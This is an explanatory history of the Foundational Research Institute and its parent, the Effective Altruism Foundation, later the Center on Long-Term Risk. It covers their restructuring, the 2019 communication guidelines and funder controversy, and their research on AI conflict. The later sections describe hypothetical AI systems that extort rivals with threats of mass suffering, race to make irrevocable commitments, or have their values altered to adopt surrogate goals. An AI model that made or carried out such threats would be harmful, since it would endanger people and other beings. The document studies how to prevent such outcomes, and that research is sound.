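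FRI had a partial defence. Its fears about suffering subroutines depend heavily on the answer to Johnson's question, but its other scenarios depend on it much less. Nearly everyone who thinks a digital mind can suffer would agree that a faithful copy of a human brain could, so a future in which such copies were tortured would be terrible on almost any theory. The same goes for threats against living people. Someone unsure whether simple programs can suffer could reasonably have given those cases more attention.

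### Was conflict a later idea?

The early texts do not support a two-stage history in which FRI first feared indifferent and malicious AI, then recognized the risk of conflict between AIs around 2018.

Tomasik's essay on space colonization already has a long section on compromise. He thought opponents of colonization had almost no chance of stopping it, so they should offer to accept it in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. Two groups funding opposite campaigns could also cancel their donations and fund something they both wanted. He had resisted this idea when Shulman first suggested it. Tomasik edited the essay later, but the last major update he listed was in October 2013. In a June 2016 report, Gloor wrote that FRI and others had already thought "a great deal" about promoting better values and cooperation.

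That was mostly about cooperation between people with different moral views. The early texts contain less about fighting between AIs. Tomasik mentioned AIs that might simulate countless battles to plan a war. Gloor's 2016 report lists warfare between AIs that meet while colonizing space as one of three ways an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering. The original report doesn't mention extortion, but the 2017 paper does, describing a superintelligence that creates suffering minds to pressure a rival that cares about them. Althaus and Gloor's article also describes extortion, but its current version dates from August 2019, so it is weaker evidence of what they thought in 2016.

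One idea for dealing with threats also dates from before 2018. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals, which give anyone making threats a harmless target, in unpublished work at the institute in 2016. That date deserves some caution because it is the organization's own and the work is unpublished. But the same page lists a public blog post by Baumann from 2017 that gave the idea its name, which would still put it before 2018. Yudkowsky came up with something similar independently.

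Conflict received more attention over time. Tomasik's list of priorities included promoting a single world power to prevent destructive conflicts between AIs, but he scored it 1 out of 10, the lowest on the list. None of Gloor's fail-safe measures in 2016 dealt with war between AIs. In their 2017 recommendations, Sotala and Gloor mentioned extortion or coercion three times, twice as a consideration in designing an AI's goals and once as a topic for research in economics, game theory or decision theory. FRI's plans for 2018 listed six research areas, and one of the two questions in the last area was how to stop superintelligent AIs from "causing suffering in conflict situations". By then, decision theory, which can help explain how AIs would bargain, was a separate area.

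The turn to conflict was therefore mainly a change of emphasis, though a large one for an institute with only a handful of researchers. FRI's researchers had written about war between AIs by June 2016 and, by the institute's own account, had a proposal for defusing threats that same year. If they had good reason at the time to think conflict was the better subject, money spent on less promising work from then on would be better described as misdirected than as premature. "Premature" would be more plausible if nobody could have thought of working on AI conflict before 2018, because a donor might then have done better to save the money until someone did.

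## Why did the groups change course between 2016 and 2020?

FRI's growing interest in AI conflict was part of a larger change at its parent organization. At the end of 2016, EAF had the equivalent of about 25 full-time staff, who worked on animals, poverty, poker players, student groups and the far future. By early 2020, it had a team of six in a London office and worked mainly on s-risks. EAF explained the change in yearly plans and reviews, which included frank lists of mistakes. It said that it had managed its growth badly, that its fundraising model had not spread beyond poker, that it had come to think s-risk research more pressing than its other work, and that other effective altruists had criticized its moral advocacy.

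### Too many projects

Adriano Mannino, president of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), resigned late in 2016. EAF called him "the main creative mind behind many of our activities" and wrote that the movement in the German-speaking countries would not have grown so fast without him. It mentioned "strategic differences" between him and management, his plans to research and write, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he hoped to co-found. It didn't describe the differences, which could have concerned the speed of growth, the balance between campaigning and research, or something else. His resignation is therefore better evidence of when the change began than of why.

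The managers who stayed began to restructure the Effective Altruism Foundation. It warned donors that its plans for 2017 were only a general outline and that it wanted to concentrate on fewer core areas. In its review of 2017, it wrote of the previous year's expansion that it "had grown too fast without adequate long-term planning in some areas". By the time of that review, it was down to 18.5 full-time staff. It thought the smaller team had achieved about as much as the larger one because people could coordinate more easily. That was its own estimate, and a year earlier it had admitted that it lacked the resources to measure its progress properly.

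About half of the reduction came from spinning off Sentience Politics, the animal project. Sentience Politics began expanding abroad in the second half of 2016, but EAF abandoned the expansion early in 2017. In June, EAF announced that the project would split into two independent organizations. One kept the name and the Swiss ballot campaigns. The other, the Sentience Institute, took over the research on how to campaign for animals, with a $60,000 starting grant from EAF.

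EAF made the Swiss campaigns independent of its research because it thought this would give them a better chance of success. It did not describe the animal work as a mistake, and Jonas Vollmer, one of its leaders, stayed on the board of Sentience Politics. EAF kept its research on wild animals as a side project because it considered this one of its strongest niches, but from then on funded it only with donations earmarked for it. In January 2019, that project also became independent when it merged with another group.

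EAF's first attempt at a new strategy, in early 2017, was supposed to fix these problems. It largely failed because it was too comprehensive and rigid, and the staff held too few meetings on the main questions. The staff started again late that year with smaller goals. Meanwhile, EAF had stopped calling itself a think tank and become a "project incubator", which would launch and run whatever projects served its vision. Within about a year, it was describing itself as an organization that conducts and coordinates research.

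In *Our plans for 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk admitted that it had still been "substantially uncertain" about its strategic goals at the end of 2018 and had never developed a reliable routine for annual planning. EAF and its successor thus found fault with their own focus or planning in four yearly reviews in a row. Such similar complaints over four years are hard to explain by candour alone, although any organization that publishes its mistakes will find some. The 2017 list, for example, includes an overpriced interior design for the new office.

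### A fundraising model that stayed in poker

REG, the poker project, had collected around €3 million from the poker industry since 2014, and the two largest online poker sites were supporting its recommended charities. By the end of 2017, however, extra work in the industry no longer brought in much extra money, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2018.

EAF had tried the same approach in daily fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate responsibility, and consulting and finance. None of these attempts succeeded, although people who bet on athletes' performances or trade for a living might be expected to think about odds much as poker players do. EAF concluded that the model was not worth pursuing outside poker and decided to advise wealthy individuals and foundations instead.

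This is the clearest case of the period in which a group tried something and learned that it didn't work. EAF regretted only that it hadn't given up a few months earlier, when, according to its review of 2017, it already had enough evidence to do so.

The poker money also had a second problem, which became more serious as EAF's priorities changed. EAF now wanted to pay for individual scholars, research groups and organizations that hardly anyone had heard of. A poker player who gives to a malaria charity because of the evidence for bed nets is not an obvious backer for an unknown student of decision theory. In late 2018, EAF expected to raise more than $4 million that year for other charities and causes, with only about 15% going to work on the long-term future. (Among the poker donations, the share for 2018 turned out to be about 34%.)

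### "We changed our strategy too slowly"

In its list of mistakes for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote, "We changed our strategy too slowly". It said it had put too little into strategic planning after realizing that its old fundraising was a poor fit for its new priorities, and so had used its staff's time less well than it could have.

EAF's managers regretted waiting too long to leave the old fundraising after they saw that the approach no longer fitted. They did not write that they should have saved the money from 2014 or 2015, or that nobody should have started REG, so their regret is not an admission that EAF had acted too early.

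By then EAF was handing over its community building as well. A year earlier, it had still planned to spend 28% of its 2018 budget on this work, but it had already changed the aim. Good introductions to effective altruism already existed in German, thanks partly to other organizations, so EAF wanted to deepen the involvement of existing members of the community rather than attract new people. It planned to judge conferences and local groups mainly by how many people went on to individual career coaching, and it developed a separate measure for people who changed their career plans to reduce s-risks.

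In late 2018, EAF went further and began transferring the work to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, the Local Effective Altruism Network and the local groups themselves. EAF said it wanted to focus more on its core priorities. It also stopped letting donors earmark gifts for REG, its poker project, or for FRI, except perhaps for large donations. Previously, someone who liked REG but cared little about the far future could fund REG alone. Now a donation supported everything EAF did, and EAF described its current focus as the worst s-risks from advanced AI.

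EAF later admitted that it had not foreseen how much its turn towards s-risk research would change its staff's daily work and responsibilities. People who had joined to run conferences or advise donors were now working for a research group.

### Why research on s-risks looked more pressing

EAF's case for its new priority developed over several years. In 2017, it rewrote its vision to give "special attention" to steering the future away from s-risks. Max Daniel's talk in Boston that June drew considerable attention to the idea among effective altruists, and the new Global Priorities Institute at Oxford cited FRI's work in its research agenda. EAF also surveyed FRI's researchers on basic strategic questions to help it choose between projects. It found the answers useful but wasn't sure they justified the time the survey took.

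By the end of 2019, the argument had become more specific. The institute's new research agenda ranked s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. The Center on Long-Term Risk told donors that its priorities made sense to people who saw at least a 5–10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) within 20 years. When Tomasik set FRI's early priorities, he had expected powerful AI to arrive much later. Someone who takes the nearer date seriously has a reason to prefer research on AI to an effort to change public values, which might take generations to succeed.

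There is less evidence about how EAF directly compared the two kinds of work. EAF judged research on s-risks more pressing than public moral advocacy, but said so only in a parenthesis ("which we consider more pressing anyway"). In the main clause of that sentence, it cited a different reason for the change, feedback from other people.

### Feedback from the rest of the movement

Most effective altruists who worked on the long-term future wanted above all to prevent human extinction, so that a very large and happy civilization could follow. The s-risk groups shared their interest in AI, but the two sides hardly worked together until 2018. CLR thought its ideas had received less attention as a result. It had therefore spent four years asking for outside comments and visiting other research groups. In response to what it heard, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research,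 and it encouraged others who cared about s-risks to do the same.

EAF didn't say when it made the decision, but its research plans narrow down the date. For 2017, it planned to study ethical views that give special weight to suffering. For 2018, ethics was still the first area on FRI's list, including how to fit "tranquilism", Lukas Gloor's theory of why reducing suffering should come before creating happiness, into the wider debate about future populations. The plans for 2019 covered decision theory and bargaining, fail-safe measures, approaches to AI alignment, and broad questions of strategy, but had no item on ethics. So EAF had moved away from arguing about values, at least in its research, by late 2018.

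Feedback doesn't explain all of the decline in moral advocacy. Sentience Politics, which had done much of EAF's public campaigning about values, left in 2017 for organizational reasons. EAF said that outside comments both changed its leaders' minds and supported a choice the leaders already favoured, but its account doesn't show how much the comments changed their minds.

### Two sets of guidelines

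The outside influence became more formal in 2019. EAF worked with Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the large US funder Open Philanthropy, on guidelines for writing about the long-term future, with a separate document for each side.

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, addressed people focused on reducing suffering. They worried that someone might try to cause human extinction, or obstruct people who are preventing it, if that person thought the future would contain more bad than good, believed in maximizing what they personally value whatever others think, and took ideas literally enough to act on them. EAF's leaders thought any such attempt would probably fail or backfire, and so increase suffering. They also thought it would betray everyone with other values.

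They therefore asked writers to do four things:

- avoid leaving readers with the thought that causing extinction might be good
- present opposing views fairly
- promote compromise
- put vivid descriptions of suffering in context

In general, the guidelines recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They told writers to put honesty first if it conflicted with cooperation, and they took no position on whether moral advocacy as such was uncooperative. They covered personal blogs, books and scholarly publications as well as talks.

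EAF's leaders said openly that they expected to benefit from joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to large donors and talented recruits. They feared that other researchers who didn't trust them would shut them out of the networks that mattered most for work on AI.

*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead 2019) asked writers who were not suffering-focused to acknowledge that the future might contain tragedy or great suffering even if humanity survives. It also asked them to make clear when an argument assumes that bringing many happy future generations into existence is very good, since suffering-focused readers may disagree. Where it seemed useful and the audience was receptive, they were also to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms. Five organizations endorsed the guidelines, including 80,000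 Hours and Open Philanthropy, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman.

Both sides made concessions, but EAF conceded more. Beckstead asked writers to add a worry and state an assumption. EAF's leaders asked theirs to consider leaving out one of their more important claims, or else to print the best arguments against it. In return, EAF got to give feedback on work that had far more readers than anything FRI published. Stefan Torges, EAF's co-director, told a colleague in July 2019 that this included key material at 80,000 Hours and Ord's forthcoming book.

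### The million-dollar grant

That same month, EAF received $1,000,000 to spend over two years on research and general operations. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the grant under July 2019. Open Philanthropy recommended it, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated it.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date" because it thought speculative work focused on suffering could do harm unless people communicated about it carefully. It said a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share. It classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community. The grant provided $500,000 a year, about half of the $994,000 that EAF's successor budgeted for 2020.

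The sharpest criticism came from Simon Knutsson, a philosopher and former FRI researcher. Knutsson (2019) objected that EAF and a funder's employee had privately coordinated to influence which ideas about ethics people would publish. He quoted the message Torges sent him with both documents on 18 July. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", though he expected the debate to improve overall.

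Knutsson also said that on 26 July, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had accepted. The paper discussed the "world destruction argument", the objection that some moral theories imply it could be right to kill everyone. It argued that the objection also applies to traditional utilitarianism if happier beings would replace humanity. Knutsson refused to make changes, and Torges let the matter drop. The suggestion would not have bothered Knutsson much from most people, but he minded it from the head of an organization that had just received a large grant. By his account, EAF also told him in effect that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. EAF removed him from FRI's website at his own suggestion.

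He suspected that Open Philanthropy had made the guidelines a condition of the money. In November, he asked both organizations about this. Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. In a separate text, Knutsson (2019) reported that Torges first said he couldn't share further information and then said EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with him.

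EAF accepted part of the criticism. In the review published at the end of 2019, it admitted that it had not asked for feedback on the guidelines systematically enough and should have published them sooner. It then published them. Beckstead had not meant his document for publication, and EAF had asked readers to get permission before sharing its own document. That restriction was awkward for EAF because, as Knutsson pointed out, it advertised "full transparency".

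### How much did the funder change?

EAF expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it named Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Open Philanthropy stated that it wanted to change how groups like EAF approached the long-term future. Beckstead worked on both the guidelines and the grant, and EAF's document credits him with contributing a set of examples of wrongful violence. These facts are enough to conclude that the funder influenced how EAF talked about its ideas.

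It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy would have refused the money without the guidelines. Knutsson got the impression from one conversation with an EAF manager that it might have, but he said he didn't have conclusive evidence for everything he raised. The two organizations' silence doesn't settle the question against them, since people decline to discuss grants for many reasons. Knutsson could also no longer read the July version of EAF's guidelines. He suspected that EAF had softened the wording by September, after he complained, but EAF would not give him the earlier text.

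EAF chose to focus on AI before the July 2019 grant, so the arrival of a rich funder can't simply have turned it from an animal and anti-poverty group into an AI research group. It had spun off Sentience Politics in 2017. By the end of 2018, it was handing over its community building, had chosen s-risks from AI as its focus and had dropped ethics from its research plans. It also had $1.4 million in reserve, enough for about 18 months, so it was not desperate for money. The first draft of its guidelines dates from March 2019, also before the grant.

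A funder can still have influence before it pays. In late 2018, EAF wrote that it had laid the groundwork for important joint efforts with other effective altruism organizations, which it hoped would succeed in 2019. Its leaders may already have known what Open Philanthropy liked and disliked. EAF also depended on "a very small number of donors" for 80% of its funding then. It did not name them in its plans or describe what they wanted, so they could have had more influence than Open Philanthropy, or none. There is good evidence that a funder influenced EAF's public tone in 2019, but little evidence that one influenced its choice of subject.

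### London and a new name

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019, mainly to attract and keep staff and to be near other researchers there and in Oxford. Torges had studied what makes small research teams unusually productive, and EAF concluded from the results that it needed a proper research leader and that its researchers needed to work in the same place. It hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics who had written most of its new research agenda, and soon made him research director.

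The move was expensive. In Berlin, EAF had shared a large foundation's offices rent-free. It budgeted $925,000 for the equivalent of 12 full-time staff in 2019, or about $77,000 each, and $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 in 2020, or about $134,000 each. Some supporters disliked the decision and thought EAF had not considered it carefully, which EAF blamed on having explained it poorly.

On 6 March 2020, FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk and EAF dropped its name, except for its legal entities. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave the change of strategy as the first reason. EAF had chosen its name to reflect its work coordinating effective altruism in the German-speaking countries, which it no longer did. People in Britain would also have confused EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group, and British law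 restricts the word "institute".

The staff and their friends considered more than 600 ideas for a new name. They decided to leave "suffering" out of the name and put it in the tagline, because they had found that academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or with activism on present-day causes. That association would have been largely accurate in 2016, when EAF was filing ballot initiatives on canteen menus and the rights of primates.

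## What did the work on AI cooperation, conflict and surrogate goals propose?

By the time FRI took the name CLR, its researchers were already studying how to stop powerful AI systems from threatening or fighting one another. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out their research agenda, which appeared in instalments in December 2019 and as a single document the next month. It mostly describes open problems, but also sketches a few possible solutions. One of these, the surrogate goal, grew into a theory that CLR was still developing in 2026.

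### Why put conflict first?

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) thought AI could cause astronomical suffering through malice, accident or conflict. They prioritized conflict mainly because they were concerned about threats. In its plans for 2020, CLR wrote that threats by AI systems or their users "against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It cited the Cold War as a case where threats had endangered civilization, and thought the possible harm might grow as AI became more powerful.

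There is a reasonable argument for this. Someone making a threat has a reason to threaten whatever the target most wants to prevent. If the target is an altruist, or an AI that acts for altruists, the obvious choice is to threaten a great deal of suffering. Someone could make that choice without enjoying cruelty or making a mistake.

This explains how a threat could lead to an s-risk, but not how often anyone would make such threats or carry them out. CLR gave no estimates for the three causes. It also considered work on sadism, near misses and the rights of digital minds very important, but left it out because it didn't fit the agenda's scope. The ranking was therefore a judgement call. It had the practical advantage that people who don't prioritize s-risks also want to avoid wars between AI systems, so preventing them was the sort of shared aim Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage.

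### Why would rational agents fight?

War destroys things that both sides want. Two rational enemies who know roughly how a war would end should therefore prefer to agree to that outcome without fighting. Clifton used the political scientist James Fearon's three standard explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway. They may not trust each other to keep to a settlement. Each may have private information about its strength and a reason to lie about it. Or the prize may be impossible to divide.

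An example that Clifton borrowed from Robert Powell makes the last explanation, that the stakes can't be divided, less convincing. In a version with invented numbers, two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A war would cost each country 20, and the stronger one would win 70% of the time. The stronger country can therefore expect 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker one 30 − 20 = 10. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. This raises their expected results to 70 and 30 without dividing the territory. The remaining explanations, mistrust and private information, are the subject of much of the agenda.

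AI could make both problems better or worse. Clifton expected that AI systems might be able to commit to a course of action, rewrite themselves or build successors, and inspect one another's programs. In ordinary game theory, a one-off threat often fails because once the target has refused, carrying it out would hurt the threatener and gain nothing. An AI that could remove its own option of backing down would be able to make much more credible threats, but the same ability would also help it make credible promises. Clifton described a program, devised by Moshe Tennenholtz, that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it will cooperate even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by betraying the other. Someone would still have to verify that the code on display actually controls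 the machine.

In the part on strategy and governance, Clifton asked who would control powerful AI and how that would affect the chance of conflict. Research on international relations suggests that comparing one dominant power with several is not simple, even though a single power would have no rivals left to fight. Clifton proposed studying nuclear deterrence, ransomware and hostage-taking for lessons about threats. Clifton also suggested studying whether formal research had ever influenced important real-world decisions, a sensible question for a small institute to ask before devoting years to game theory.

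Other parts dealt with current learning systems and the people who oversee them. Researchers could train these systems to agree on a joint measure of success and punish any agent that departs from it. The harshest punishment is to hurt a defector as much as possible from then on. This can sustain cooperation in theory, but it does badly in experiments with repeated games, and Clifton considered it extremely dangerous. Human overseers add complications, because people often reject an unfair offer even when that leaves them with nothing. In one war game, human players also fought much more often when they couldn't make enforceable commitments.

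The most abstract part covers the foundations of rational choice. Clifton used a puzzle adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people receive the same letter. Each can answer C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the sender $5. Nobody's answer affects anybody else's, so each person gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But if all 20 reason alike, they get $38 each by answering C and only $5 each by answering D. Some decision theories recommend C because your choice is evidence about what people like you will do. Clifton wanted to know how AI systems would handle such cases, including cases involving distant agents they could never contact.

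The agenda warns that better knowledge of how to make binding commitments could make threats more effective. Clifton also noted that some critics thought formal models had done harm in Cold War strategy.

### Races to commit

A binding commitment is most useful to whoever makes it first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Clifton's version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other can expect to win, but if both do it at once, they crash.

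In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019), whose work CLR's grant fund supported, argued that advanced AI systems could end up racing to commit themselves first. An AI that cares only about the consequences of its actions will tend to give in to credible threats and to make threats that it expects to work. It therefore has a reason to commit itself before others do, possibly before it has thought the matter through.

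The result could be a war that neither side wanted. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AIs each commit early to resisting bullies and punishing them heavily, but they use slightly different formulas for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them to fight.

One objection is that an intelligent AI would see this coming. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early could itself stop the AI from thinking for long enough. Another objection is that brutal threats are fairly rare among people. He replied that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI might only need to change its code. For example, he recalled a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't make herself go through with it.

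This argument rests on examples, and Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races were a big problem. Such races require AI systems that can make irrevocable commitments while they still know little about their rivals. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, describes how a delay in learning about a rival's commitment could be enough to produce incompatible demands. Two AIs each instruct a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither learns what the other has done until it is too late. A promise to back down if the demands clash may not help, because a rival that knows about the promise can exploit it by demanding more.

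Clifton had suggested a more careful commitment, in which each side would carry out its threat only if the other refused a particular split of the prize. Both sides should prefer this to risking a crash, but it works only if they calculate the same split. It would therefore not have helped Kokotajlo's two AIs, whose trouble began because they had different ideas of fairness.

### Giving a threat a harmless target

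Surrogate goals avoid the argument about fairness by making the threatened harm less terrible while leaving the demands unchanged. Tobias Baumann gave an example in his 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Alice wants to stay alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her own values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he creates the sphere and Alice stays alive.

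To illustrate the benefit, suppose a threatener demands 40 from an AI and threatens something the AI's owner values at 100. The AI gives in 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The owner's expected loss is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52.

Now the owner gives the AI a surrogate goal, and the threatener targets that goal instead. The AI takes the new threat as seriously as the old one and still gives in 80% of the time. The owner still loses 40 when the AI gives in, but loses nothing of value when the threatener carries out the threat. The expected loss falls to 0.8 × 40 = 32.

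The threatener's incentives are unchanged. If the threatener loses 5 by carrying out either threat, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 31 in both cases. The owner can make the harmless target more attractive by slightly reducing the threatener's loss from attacking it. In Clifton's own payoff table, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat against the real goal and 1.9 by carrying out one against the surrogate.

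The owner in this example still pays four times out of five, so a surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion. It does remove the harm from threats that fail, which matters most to someone worried about s-risks. If the threatened harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the surrogate goal would still reduce the owner's expected loss to 32, from 2,032.

The owner also has to keep the AI as willing to give in to threats against the surrogate as it is to threats against the real goal. Refusing threats against the surrogate is harmless, and if the AI refused 60% of them, the owner would expect to lose only 16. But the threatener would then expect to gain just 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 5 = 13, and would do better by going back to threatening the real goal, where the AI still gives in 80% of the time.

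Baumann listed other conditions. The surrogate should be something rare, so that the AI doesn't waste effort on it in everyday life. It has to be separate from what the owner really values. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone who fears death, because a single killing would violate both goals. It also helps if the surrogate harm can grow, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

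Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar idea but thought it would fail because the modified agent would want to change itself again. Alice now really cares about platinum spheres, so she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, and then another. Baumann thought Alice could commit to making no further changes, but wasn't sure this was a satisfactory answer. Clifton worried about repeated changes because each new surrogate must be a little more attractive to threaten than the last.

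### Will the threatener believe it?

The threatener must believe that the AI cares about the surrogate, but people usually infer what others value from what they do. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of someone who often takes trouble to avoid death, and so evidently wants to live. An ideal surrogate goal leaves no such evidence, because it has no effect on ordinary behaviour. The owner could create some by having the AI spend resources on preventing platinum spheres, but that would be a waste. Baumann hoped that developers could solve this problem by building AI systems whose goals anyone could inspect. If the threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate, the owner is no worse off than without it, provided the AI still responds to real threats as before.

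Another problem is that only the threatener may know how hard each threat would be to carry out. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled this difficulty as varying randomly around an average. If the two threats are equally difficult on average, the threatener will prefer the surrogate only half the time. The owner can make the surrogate easier to attack, but that makes threats more attractive and weakens the owner's bargaining position. By Baumann's formulas, making it easier by two standard deviations of either threat's difficulty raises the chance of deflecting the threat from 50% to about 92%, but makes the expected bargaining loss about 3.6 times as large.

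Baumann noted that this could still be a good trade if the threatened harm is terrible enough. In a companion paper, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) considered a threatener who is unsure how well a threat against the surrogate would work, and found that a cautious one might stick to the familiar target unless the surrogate looked far more vulnerable. Baumann left open whether real situations would have this feature. But both models show that the result in the numerical example, where the owner gives up almost nothing, depends on each side knowing a lot about the other.

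### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In their setting, the players in a game send representatives, who could be lawyers, officials or AI systems, to choose moves for them. By default, the players tell their representatives to play as well as they can.

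The players can also give different instructions. They can restrict which moves the representatives may choose and tell them to value the outcomes differently. Call the original game Γ, the modified game Γˢ, and the outcome when the representatives play a game Π. The players' real preferences are u. The modified game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the original if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player.

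The same u appears on both sides, so the players judge the result by what they really want, whatever they told their representatives to pursue. "With certainty" means that the change must leave every player at least as well off however the representatives would have played the original game, not just help on average.

Their main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, with a payoff of 5 for the invader and −5 for the victim, so by default both bring armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

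The countries can agree to leave their armies at home. They also tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. In each cell, the first number is for Aliceland and the second for Bobbesia.

| What happens | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
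| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. In three of the four cases, nothing changes. In the fourth, an argument between unarmed leaders replaces the war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

Nobody has to predict how likely war was to see that the agreement leaves neither country worse off. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, war would have broken out in one case in 16, and the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country gains 4 if war was otherwise certain and loses nothing if it would never have happened.

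The proof needs two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a move when another is better whatever the opponent does, and removing such moves doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer called these assumptions very weak, and for a single game they are. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

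That condition again requires trust, or at least some way of checking. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studied SPIs that use promises anyone watching the game can check afterwards. One example is disarmament, a promise not to use certain moves. It is easier to see whether an army has crossed a border than to find out what an official privately wants, so such promises require less of the parties than a full inspection of each other's goals.

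### What if everyone becomes more aggressive?

Vojta Kovařík raised a more basic objection in *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021), which the Center on Long-Term Risk includes in its short list of articles on the subject. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes conflict less harmful, and people who know this may prepare for conflict differently long before any particular dispute begins.

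Kovařík imagined merchants who send caravans through a forest full of bandits. If the bandits carry real weapons, a caravan that gives in gets a payoff of 3 and one that resists gets −2, so it makes sense to give in. If the caravans promise to treat an unarmed demand just like an armed one, and the bandits leave their weapons at home, giving in is worth 4 and resisting is worth 9. Merchants will then start to send caravans that resist, and once the bandits notice, they have a reason to bring the weapons back.

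This can happen without any merchant planning it. If some caravans happen to be more stubborn than others, the stubborn ones will earn more, and merchants will send more like them. Kovařík concluded that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) would work in some settings and fail in others, but still thought them worth studying.

Oesterheld replied that he knew about this condition and didn't find it so unrealistic. Suppose two people in a dispute each hire a lawyer and agree to pay the lawyers according to the modified game. A client may beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer's fee depends on ignoring such pleas. Similarly, an AI that adopts a surrogate goal at once will make all its later decisions with that goal in mind. Oesterheld accepted that a long delay would be a problem, because someone who plans to hand their affairs to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years might make many decisions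 differently in the meantime. He also accepted that he and Conitzer had written little in their paper about when the condition holds.

By the end of this exchange, Kovařík and Oesterheld agreed on how an SPI could fail and differed mainly over how often it would. Oesterheld's reply works well for a single dispute, or for an AI that changes its values once and for all. It works less well for companies that release a new AI agent every few months and keep whichever type earns the most, a situation close to Kovařík's forest.

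DiGiovanni has since tried to specify exactly what must stay the same. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whether or not its rival has joined an SPI. This looks fair to the rival, but the AI may have chosen 60% only because it expected the rival to join, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. Researchers still disagree about whether a good SPI has to rule this out.

### Would each side agree to it?

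A deal that benefits everyone can still fail if each side holds out for something better. Oesterheld himself found such a gap in the theory. His paper with Conitzer compares the modified game with the default, but players who can rewrite their representatives' instructions have many other options, and one player might prefer a third game. The players could also disagree about which SPI to use, which would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one.

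DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé addressed these problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In their model, each player submits a program that can respond to the other players' programs. A transformation of these programs is an SPI if it leaves every player at least as well off as the original programs would, whatever those programs were.

They called their main method renegotiation. Each program starts with its usual demands. If the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes less destructive outcomes, and they adopt one if their proposals match. In an example from DiGiovanni's later agenda, two AIs must decide what values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share of the successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail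 to agree, but they fight for control without the doomsday device.

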